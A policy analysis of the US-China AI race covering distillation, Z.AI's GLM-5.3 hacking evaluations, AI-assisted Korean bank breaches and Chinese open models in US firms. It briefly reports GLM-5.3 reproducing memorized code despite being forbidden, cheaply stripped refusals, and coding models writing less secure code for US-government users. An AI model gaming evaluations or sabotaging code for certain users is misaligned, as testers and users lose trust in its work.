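The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about 6.5 months of the lead that American developers should get from having more compute, ChinaTalk reports. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months. The institute's estimate for distillation draws on evidence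 such as the R1 experiments.

That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to the seven that Epoch AI measured. The estimate fits less well if the real lead is nine months, as ChinaTalk's adjustment implies. In that case, either distillation recovered only four of the 13 months or American developers have some advantage besides compute. ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of following together recover somewhat more than 6.5 months.

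Suppose the American lead is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of American to Chinese compute. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so if the lead before distillation is 13 months, each doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. A cut in American compute that lowered the ratio to 8 would reduce that lead to 9.75 months. Distillation would then reduce it to 3.25 months if it always recovers 6.5 months, or to about 4.9 months if it always recovers half the gap.

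| Ratio of American to Chinese compute | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months | Lead if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

If distillation always saves Chinese developers 6.5 months, the United States would lose its lead by giving up three quarters of its compute. If distillation instead closes half the gap, the United States would keep half its present lead after the same cut. The second assumption seems closer to the truth, since a follower has less to learn from a model that is only slightly better. The first also gives absurd results when American developers have less than four times the compute of Chinese ones, because it implies that copying American models would put Chinese models ahead of them.

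If better countermeasures made distillation half as effective, the United States could halve its compute and still be at least as far ahead as it is today. Its lead would be 6.5 months on the first assumption or 7.3 months on the second.

But the same logarithmic relationship that limits what a compute cut sacrifices also limits how much it slows progress. Halving American compute delays American models by only 3.25 months, after which they advance at their old speed, so a government that wanted to keep slowing them down would have to keep cutting compute.

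The two assumptions lead to very different results for a complete halt. Chinese developers working alone would need 13 months to reach the level at which the Americans had stopped. If distillation saves them a fixed 6.5 months, they would catch up after 6.5 months. If it only ever closes half the remaining gap, they would catch up only when their own research reached that level, after the full 13 months. In that case, a halt by the United States alone would delay the frontier by 13 months, about twice as long as the measured lead suggests.

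All of this assumes that a change in American policy takes effect at once, but Chinese developers could keep learning for months from American models already on the market. The effects of an American cut would also take time to appear, because models already in training would still come out. The compute ratio could change in the meantime if China made, rented or smuggled in more chips.

The calculation also leaves out recursive self-improvement. A developer with more chips can run more copies of its best model to do research. Epoch AI judged in April that the effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. If it does, each halving of compute could set the United States back by much more than 3.25 months. Chinese developers want the same benefit. The American think tank CNAS (2026) notes that MiniMax already claims its M2.7 model assisted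 in its own training.

### Restricting compute or delaying release

A limit on compute slows the American developers directly and their followers only later, because there is less new work to copy. A delay in release affects the followers first. Every distillation campaign Anthropic has found targeted models on general sale, and it has seen no attempts on Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, neither of which was open to the general public.

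In ChinaTalk's example, learning from American models saves Chinese developers about six months. If American companies held each model back for six months longer, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap might stay much the same or even widen. Restrictions on compute would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China, and that it could combine longer holds with compute restrictions.

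With a seven-month lead and an extra six-month delay before release, the best American model on sale would at first be only about a month ahead of the best Chinese one. Newspapers would probably report that China had almost caught up, even though the Americans had much better models in their laboratories. Some customers might also leave American companies, though ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese ones.

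A delay protects the lead better than a cut in compute does because it lets American research continue. But because research continues, a delay would do little about recursive self-improvement unless a waiting period were added.

### Whether China could carry on alone

Chinese developers may have alternatives to distillation and use it because it is cheap. Beren, whose company, Zyphra, also trains on other models' outputs, thinks China has plenty of experts who could write training data as good as what Western suppliers sell. Hiring them would be slower and more expensive than distilling. If he is right, the 6.5 months mostly measure what distillation saves, and Chinese developers could recover some of the loss once they had organised their own supply of data. That possibility is a stronger objection to a slowdown of several years than to one of several months.

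Brookings also doubts that distillation fully explains Chinese progress, since it can improve a model only so far. It cites original Chinese research that American scientists recognise and the large share of Chinese researchers at leading AI conferences. Anthropic itself says Chinese developers have built models close to America's through talent, as well as distillation and loopholes in chip controls.

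Epoch AI agrees that Chinese developers have made real advances, particularly in efficiency, but sees no reason to expect them to innovate faster than American ones. Researchers need chips to test ideas, so companies with more chips can test more ideas. OpenAI and Google developed the modern language model, the scaling laws that relate performance to compute, and the first reasoning models. American companies can also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

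Distillation can only bring a Chinese developer close to its American rivals. To overtake them, it would need new ideas of its own or more compute. But a developer near parity would need only one important discovery to get ahead, and slower American research would give it more time to make one.

Chinese-made chips could change the compute ratio in the long run. Kyle Chan told a House committee that China is aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) says that Chinese policymakers have reason to pursue it even harder. The AI Futures Project expects China to make too few advanced chips of its own to matter by 2027. Epoch AI thinks the gap in capability is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years and is much less sure about later years. A slowdown of a year or two would probably end before Chinese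 chips made much difference. But if safety research needs many years, as Lifland believes, the United States couldn't count on its advantage lasting that long.

### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei wants to widen the American lead to leave more room for slowing down. A writer for the Council on Foreign Relations argues that cutting off all Chinese access to American chips, models and chipmaking tools would extend that lead from months to years.

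Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough, because when tests show China months behind, people point to some other Chinese strength that might soon make up the difference. She thinks these strengths are often exaggerated or have little to do with frontier models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and power can't replace missing chips. A few well-known researchers have gone home, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and developers in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet, which weakens the claim that China has more data.

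Other worries concern what China does with AI, such as how widely its companies use it or how many foreigners download its models. A larger American lead in the race for the best model would not remove these worries. Qian objects that people lump them in with that race and conclude that the United States must not lose its one clear advantage.

She explains why politicians keep asking for a larger lead, but she does not show that the present one is sufficient. That depends on how long safety research takes and how quickly Chinese developers would follow. A government could set the required lead in advance so that the target doesn't keep rising, for example by slowing its developers for as long as the lead stayed above four months. Applying such a rule would require better measurements, because the margin of error for DeepSeek-V3.2 is wide enough to include both five and ten months behind.

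## GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model with advanced hacking ability

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to a model that could build complete cyberattacks. Less than five months later the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.AI, published a model of roughly similar ability for anyone to download. Anthropic's restriction gave defenders those months to repair their software, but extending it would have helped them little more.

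### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Earlier AI models could find vulnerabilities but rarely turned them into working exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Claude Mythos Preview could write working exploits and also join the pieces into a complete attack, which worried Anthropic's testers most. Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* attributes the skill to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

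Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release, as Chmura (2026) recounts in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. Only members of Project Glasswing could use it, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic gave them $100 million in credits to search their own code for flaws, and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

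OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did nearly as well as Mythos Preview on some tests. It was the second model to complete one of the British government's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits, and that many of the early tests were too easy to show the difference. Anthropic's restriction therefore probably kept an unusual ability out of general use that spring.

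### Z.AI's two-week delay

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model on 14 August. The company is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, but no American agency could tell it what to publish. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI voluntarily held back the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners tested the model in the meantime.

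GLM-5.3 has the same pretrained base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Z.AI improved it by adding more tasks and computing power to the training after pretraining, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. This fits Beren's argument that large gains now come from training that developers have to run on their own chips. It also means a limit on pretraining would not have covered the model.

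According to Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.AI said it screened users' requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals come with the downloaded model, and anyone who downloads it can cheaply remove them.

The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, notes that Z.AI did not use the MIT licence, a standard one with almost no conditions. The new licence lets people run the model, retrain it and use it commercially. A company must pass a security review only if its annual turnover exceeds $10 billion and it wants to offer GLM-5.3 as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The review requirement covers the biggest cloud companies, which could otherwise make the model easy to rent. It does not cover smaller hosts, and criminals are unlikely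 to comply with the licence.

Hardware is probably a bigger obstacle for most people. Cornelißen says the model needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory to run, many times what an ordinary home computer has. But an attacker doesn't need to own the hardware if someone else hosts a copy.

### What testers found

The most detailed evaluation, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026), concludes that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. In one test, the models attacked known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. In another, they tried to take control of programs in 100 randomly chosen tasks. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) gives the results for GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese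 AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Mythos Preview managed 6% on the second test, while two other Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, managed none.

Z.AI published its own scores for GLM-5.3 at the launch. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* compares them with those of Mythos 5, the stronger model that Anthropic released in June. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in October.

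| Tester and task | GLM-5.3 | American model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: complete exploits in V8 | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic: taking control of a program | 4% of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Z.AI: finding vulnerabilities (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.AI: building exploits (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Z.AI: building exploits within six hours (ExploitGym) | 130 tasks | Mythos 5: 247 tasks |
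| Irregular: multistage attacks | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set |

Anthropic's V8 test also came from ExploitBench, but Z.AI's much higher percentage gives credit for partial progress, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits.

GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of Anthropic's V8 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Two equally good models could easily differ by that much through chance, and a difference of two tasks in a hundred is even weaker evidence. Anthropic's results place GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview but don't show which is better. According to Z.AI's figures, GLM-5.3 is well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits but level with it at finding flaws.

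Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. Over about a day, with less than an hour of human attention, the model found several in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. In a separate trial, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. That took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40 at Z.AI's prices. Security professionals ran these demonstrations, so the results are better evidence that the model saves experts time than that it turns a beginner into an expert.

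Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so it had reasons to describe a free Chinese model as dangerous. But CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had reached a similar view on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier on CAISI's combined cyber tests. The US government is not neutral either, but Z.AI's own figures also put the model close to the frontier but behind it.

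Irregular's scenarios come closer to a real intrusion because a model has to choose a route into a simulated network, move between machines and recover when an approach fails. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks and completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. This is a generous standard, since a model can fail most of its attempts and still pass. Those failures matter less to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed than to one who would be exposed by a failed attempt.

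In a separate test, Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The firm reviewed successful runs and found that code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of them. A model that has memorized the original code can spot the change without working out why it is unsafe. In further tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had forbidden it. American models also use memorized code, so this doesn't make GLM-5.3 look better than its rivals, but tests built on public code can exaggerate how well any of these models would find flaws in code they have never seen.

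### How far open models trail on hacking

Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 launched about four months apart, which agrees with CAISI's estimate. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months for two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

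One of AISI's two methods was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from those that need no technical skill to those that would challenge an expert, according to The Decoder. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. CAISI independently compared the same two models and also found their hacking ability similar.

Other tests suggest different gaps. Security researchers at dualuse gave GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.6 ten tasks based on flaws they had found themselves, including one at a major American bank. GLM-5.1 did better, although its developer had allegedly trained it on Opus 4.6's outputs. Irregular's scenarios suggest a longer gap, because the firm first saw this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

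Four months is a reasonable estimate for the gap between the public launches of Mythos and GLM-5.3, or about six counting from February, when Anthropic already had Mythos. A government planning to restrict hacking ability should also expect the time available to vary, depending on when a foreign developer reaches the same level and whether it chooses to publish its model.

### What the head start achieved

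Defenders had 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. In that time, Glasswing members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

That figure counts every flaw found, whether or not it has been fixed. After a model reports a flaw, someone has to confirm it and tell the software's maintainers. They have to write a fix, and then every user has to install it. Z.AI's own search reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, but only 53 were public by the August launch. The rest were under embargo while Z.AI notified the projects. Researchers often keep a flaw secret until a fix exists, so some of those projects may not have had one when the weights came out two weeks after the launch.

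Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Chmura predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase, because AI shortens the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it. The $20 exploit by GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, started from flaws that were already public. A hospital or small company that takes months to install patches may therefore have gained little from Glasswing by August.

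Some of the 10,000 flaws would have been found anyway. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, and that the security firm Aisle claimed its own system outperformed Mythos in several tests. Anthropic's credits and donations, which paid people to look for flaws, may also explain part of the result.

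The value of the restriction also depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise. If it had published the weights in April, attackers would have had the ability almost five months sooner. If it had sold hosted access with strong safeguards, as it did with Fable 5 in June, attackers would have had to get past those safeguards first, so the restriction would have made less difference.

If Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to defenders for a full year, anyone could still have downloaded a comparable model for the last seven months of that year. But the stronger Mythos 5 remained available only to selected users, and Z.AI had not matched it at building exploits. A developer that restricts each new model can keep giving defenders a better tool than the public has. Defenders get a lead of a few months with each generation, which is useful if they can fix flaws quickly but much less useful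 if the fixes take a year to reach most users.

GLM-5.3's release makes the June order against Anthropic look weaker. Lutnick acted after researchers got Fable to write one exploit. Eleven weeks later, anyone could download a model that writes exploits with its safeguards removed. The same order in September would still have denied foreigners the stronger abilities of Fable and Mythos 5, but it could not have kept them from getting an exploit-writing tool. Only Beijing had direct authority over Z.AI. It allowed the weights to be released, though it has since drafted export licences for AI models.

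### The case for giving defenders the weights

Z.AI argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not just the few companies that control closed models. Glasswing initially had room for about 50 organisations. Many widely used programs depend on a handful of volunteers, who would have had to wait for someone else to examine their code.

Even a well-funded team may have source code, security logs or reports of unfixed flaws that must stay on its own machines. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives the ability to run GLM-5.2 locally as a main attraction, though the team must then monitor use and control access itself. AISI also lists lower costs and protection against a provider switching the model off, as Anthropic had to do with Fable in June.

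Anthropic's evaluation also had a benefit, because its researchers reported the browser flaws they found with GLM-5.3 to the browser's maintainers. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can help defenders and want defenders to have capable AI, but they also want governments to test such models independently and developers to add safeguards.

Whether open release helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on how quickly defenders can act. A company that tests and installs patches automatically can use the model to find and fix its own flaws within days. An attacker needs only one flaw in a slower company. Giving defenders the model for a limited period before publishing it would preserve many of the benefits of open weights. Z.AI did something like this, but it gave defenders only two weeks, which is too short for most organisations to fix anything.

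### The South Korean bank breaches

A month after the weights came out, hackers broke into a series of South Korean financial companies. Seven firms reported leaks affecting more than 67,000 people, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). The stolen data included names, resident registration numbers, incomes and loan limits. Regulators saw no sign that the thieves had obtained data they could use directly to make payments, but warned that the stolen information could help them deceive customers by phone.

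The largest reported leak was at Yegaram Savings Bank, which lost data on about 40,000 customers. Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks* reports that Shinhan Bank lost data on 25,727 customers and took more than 15 hours to notice, while KB Kookmin Bank took almost 68 hours. The attackers avoided the banks' core networks and attacked weaker systems used by staff, contractors and loan agents. They probably also tried passwords stolen in earlier breaches.

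The American security firm CrowdStrike published its analysis on 7 October. It had found folders that the attacker left open to the internet, which contained settings and records of work with AI models. These files showed that the attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese program that lets AI models probe a network for weaknesses. The attacker ran it mainly with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*.

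These records are fairly strong evidence of which models the attacker used but much weaker evidence of who the attacker was. CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker seeking money, based on ARTEX and on instructions written in Chinese, but it named no known group. One session contained details for a résumé, including a university in Guangdong. But The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) points out that the user first gave a birth date that would make the person 19 at most and later an age of 26. Police had traced 28 internet addresses and found that most hid the attacker's real location. In The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, warned against blaming China because of a Chinese tool, since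 anyone in the world can download and alter such models.

How much the AI contributed is also uncertain. Lim thought people alone would have needed weeks or months to attack so many firms, but Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* reported that the authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks.

The breaches are therefore poor evidence that publishing GLM-5.3 caused harm. The attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had scored zero on Anthropic's test of taking control of programs, and used GLM-5.3 in a supporting role. The attacker seems to have needed speed and persistence against badly protected systems more than advanced exploits. A ban that covered only the most capable hacking models would have left DeepSeek V4.1 Flash available.

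CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller or a relay service, not by downloading it. DeepSeek could have cut off a service that forwarded requests to its servers, but not one that ran its own copy of the published weights.

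## Chinese open-weight models in American companies

American companies use Chinese open-weight models for everyday work such as answering customers and writing software. Two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated this from April to November 2026. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, warned that American business was becoming dependent on Beijing. A slowdown in the United States could increase that dependence by holding back the American models these companies might otherwise choose. But the committees' evidence suggests that companies could replace most of the Chinese models fairly easily if they had an equally cheap alternative.

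### What the committees found

On 29 April the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They asked which Chinese models the companies used, why they had chosen them and what contact they had with the developers, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). In July they extended the inquiry to the delivery company DoorDash. All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The Homeland Security Committee's foreword to the report of 20 November says the committees also held classified briefings and closed meetings with federal agencies, AI developers and academics. The report calls the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

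Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen. A year later, Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". Both statements could be true if Airbnb relies mostly on Qwen for customer support and mostly on American models elsewhere.

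Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and sold it under its own name. SpaceX bought Anysphere in August. Cursor has since told the committees that it will "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. It can do this more easily than most companies because SpaceX develops its own Grok models.

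DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of these models, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months. It said it could stop most other uses almost immediately.

The committees did not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law. They also did not establish that Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or leak at any of them, Yeni Şafak reports. Running a model on American servers keeps customers' data away from its Chinese developer, but the model could still behave badly. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites a test by the consultancy Booz Allen, in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote less secure code when told that the user worked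 for the US government. The institute adds that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the committees vague on security and points out that DoorDash already treats its models' outputs as untrusted. These findings matter more when a model writes a bank's software than when it summarises calls about holiday rentals.

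The report also warns about GLM-5.3, whose refusal rate fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% after someone spent an estimated $4,400 removing its safeguards. The danger there comes from attackers who download the model, and stopping Airbnb from using Qwen would not reduce it.

### Why use is hard to trace

A company that downloads weights needs no account with the developer and receives no bills. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none, so their use of Chinese models would not have appeared in a Chinese company's sales figures.

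A model becomes harder to trace once a company adapts and renames it. Cursor's customers learned that Composer 2 was built on Kimi only after an independent developer identified the base model. Another company might build a product on Cursor without knowing that Kimi was involved.

An inspector who has a model's weights can often tell that it was adapted from another model, because further training usually leaves most of the original weights nearly unchanged. Customers rarely have the weights, since companies usually sell access to an adapted model and keep its weights. Distillation is harder to detect, because the student model has its own weights, which may have no recognisable similarity to the teacher's. To identify the teacher, the inspector would need the training records.

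Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. Download counts don't measure use, however, since a single download may be for a brief test or may serve millions of customers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of American usage in August, according to Uren. That figure may understate Chinese models' share because it excludes companies that run their own copies. But it also excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and OpenRouter probably attracts customers who shop around for low prices, both of which would make Chinese models' share look larger than it is.

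The widely repeated claim that 80% of American AI startups use Chinese models is wrong. CIW's *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* explains the error, but repeats the claim in its summary. The figure comes from Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who was describing only the 20 to 30% of applicants to his firm that ran open models. This means 16 to 24% of all applicants used Chinese models in late 2025. The share has probably grown since then, but nobody has a reliable figure for American business as a whole.

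### Why developers give weights away

When a model's weights are public, any company with suitable servers can sell access to the model, and these hosts compete on price.

If a host rents a server for $20 an hour and the server produces 20 million tokens in that time, its computing cost is $1 per million tokens. If it charges $3, a rival with the same weights can charge $2 and still profit. Competition pushes the price towards $1, and none of the hosts has to recover the cost of training. A developer that keeps its weights private has no competitor selling the same model, so it can charge more, and it has to if customers are to pay for its training runs.

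The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. That comparison covers models that customers use over the internet, not those they run themselves. In the example above, a company that rents its own server pays $14,400 for a 30-day month, whether the server is busy or idle. If the company needs only a billion tokens in that time, a host would charge it about $1,000. Running a free model privately saves money only for heavy users, though lighter users may do it to keep their data in-house.

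Developers can benefit from publishing weights even if hosts earn most of the money. Alibaba can rent computing power to companies that build on its Qwen models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes this as giving the weights away and selling the products around them. Outside programmers also adapt published models and find their faults. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Publishing weights also brings Chinese developers foreign customers who would not send their data to China. Those developers need fewer chips, too, because other companies run the models on their own.

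The same incentives exist outside China. Meta, which earned its money from advertising, began publishing its Llama models in 2023. Nvidia publishes models because people who run them need chips (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

A developer that mainly sells models finds it harder to make money this way, because any host can undercut its prices. Some Chinese developers' newer licences therefore require certain large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and the committees say that the "monetization phase has begun". Most Chinese licences are still permissive. The Manhattan Institute reports that, among models with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese releases carry one of two standard licences with very few conditions, compared with 29% of American ones.

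A stricter licence for a new model does not change the terms of an older one, so DoorDash can keep using the copies it has, but they will fall behind newer models. Chinese developers would gain bargaining power mainly over companies that wanted the latest version and could not get an equally good model elsewhere.

### Chinese state support

The committees say that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help Chinese developers absorb heavy losses. Public announcements give the size of some of this support.

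| Type of support | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fund | National AI fund, set up in January 2025 | About 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) for the whole industry |
| State shareholders | Funding round for Z.AI in March 2025, with money from funds owned by the city of Hangzhou | Over 1 billion yuan ($140 million) from all investors |
| Subsidised computing | Shanghai's vouchers for renting computing power, announced in July 2025 | 600 million yuan ($84 million) |
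| Policy on open source | The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 | No fixed sum |

A plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, calls for open-source projects with "international influence" and encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to them. Some provinces have also cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips.

These sums matter to a small developer. Z.AI lost about 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of just over 300 million, so a billion yuan of new investment would have covered about four months of losses. American hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks can sell Chinese models cheaply mainly because the models run efficiently and the weights are free. The hosts pay for their own chips and power, so subsidies in China don't explain the low prices. State money may have helped pay for training, though, which makes it easier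 for developers to give the models away.

### Whether Beijing planned the dependence

The committees believe that Beijing spreads open-weight models to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a combination of "low-cost technology exports" and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning that customers who adopt the technology find it hard to stop using it. The researchers' statement and the State Council's plan are together good evidence that some people in the Chinese state want foreign companies to rely on Chinese AI.

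There is weaker evidence that Beijing directed developers to publish their weights for this purpose. A hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's early work, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that publishing earned respect and attracted talented people. Baidu's chief executive had long defended closed models, but Baidu published its own weights in June 2025, apparently in response to DeepSeek, whose R1 had become popular worldwide five months earlier. The "AI Plus" plan came two months later. Beijing had supported open-source software since at least 2021, but with open-weight models it seems to have encouraged a practice that was already working.

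Independent researchers also find several motives. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a wide range of companies trying different ways to earn money from open models, with uncertain prospects. It also lists government support. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the developers' choices to both industry constraints and Beijing's priorities. Heavy losses do not prove a state plan, since OpenAI lost billions of dollars of private investors' money in 2024.

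Chinese companies probably published weights for their own reasons, and the state then supported the practice because it served Chinese interests. Beijing could still exploit foreign companies' reliance on these models. According to Hsu, Chinese authorities have reportedly discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, which would hurt companies that expect a steady supply.

How much losing Chinese models would hurt American companies depends on how easily they could switch. The chairmen compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American telephone companies bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. Workers had to climb towers to remove that equipment, whereas DoorDash could drop most of its Chinese models almost at once. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an NVIDIA letter that Microsoft (2026) also published, argues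 that open weights protect customers from being locked into one supplier. NVIDIA and Microsoft profit when more people run open models, but DoorDash's answers support their argument.

### Measures to limit use

The United States has not banned companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Most of the existing and proposed measures concern the government's own use.

| Measure | Status | Effect on a downloaded copy |
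|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek | In force | Federal civilian agencies may not run it |
| Joint security advisory of 8 September | Published, not binding | None |
| China FIREWALL Act | Proposed | Agencies would have to remove Chinese models and software built on them |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Proposed | The Defense Department could not use listed models or their derivatives |
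| The committees' 12 recommendations | Proposed | Federal contractors and critical infrastructure would face limits too |
| Public disclosure by companies | Under discussion | Companies could keep using it but would have to say so |
| Ban on all commercial use | Not in force | Companies would have to stop, but copies would remain |

The order on DeepSeek, which became public in October, does not cover other Chinese developers. Reuters had reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Some states, including Texas and New York, have also banned DeepSeek's app from government devices since early 2025.

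In the September advisory, the FBI and two other agencies warned about distillation by Chinese developers, which is a different problem from American companies' use of the finished models.

The two bills would go further than the DeepSeek order. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October. It would ban agencies from using AI models from "foreign entities of concern", with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Section 1651 names developers including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, and also covers models substantially derived from theirs, even through distillation. Neither bill is known to have become law by early December.

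The committees' recommendations would extend the ban to work under federal contracts, with a narrow waiver, and to high-risk tasks in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. They also include an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where each came from. None of the 12 recommendations had become law when the report came out.

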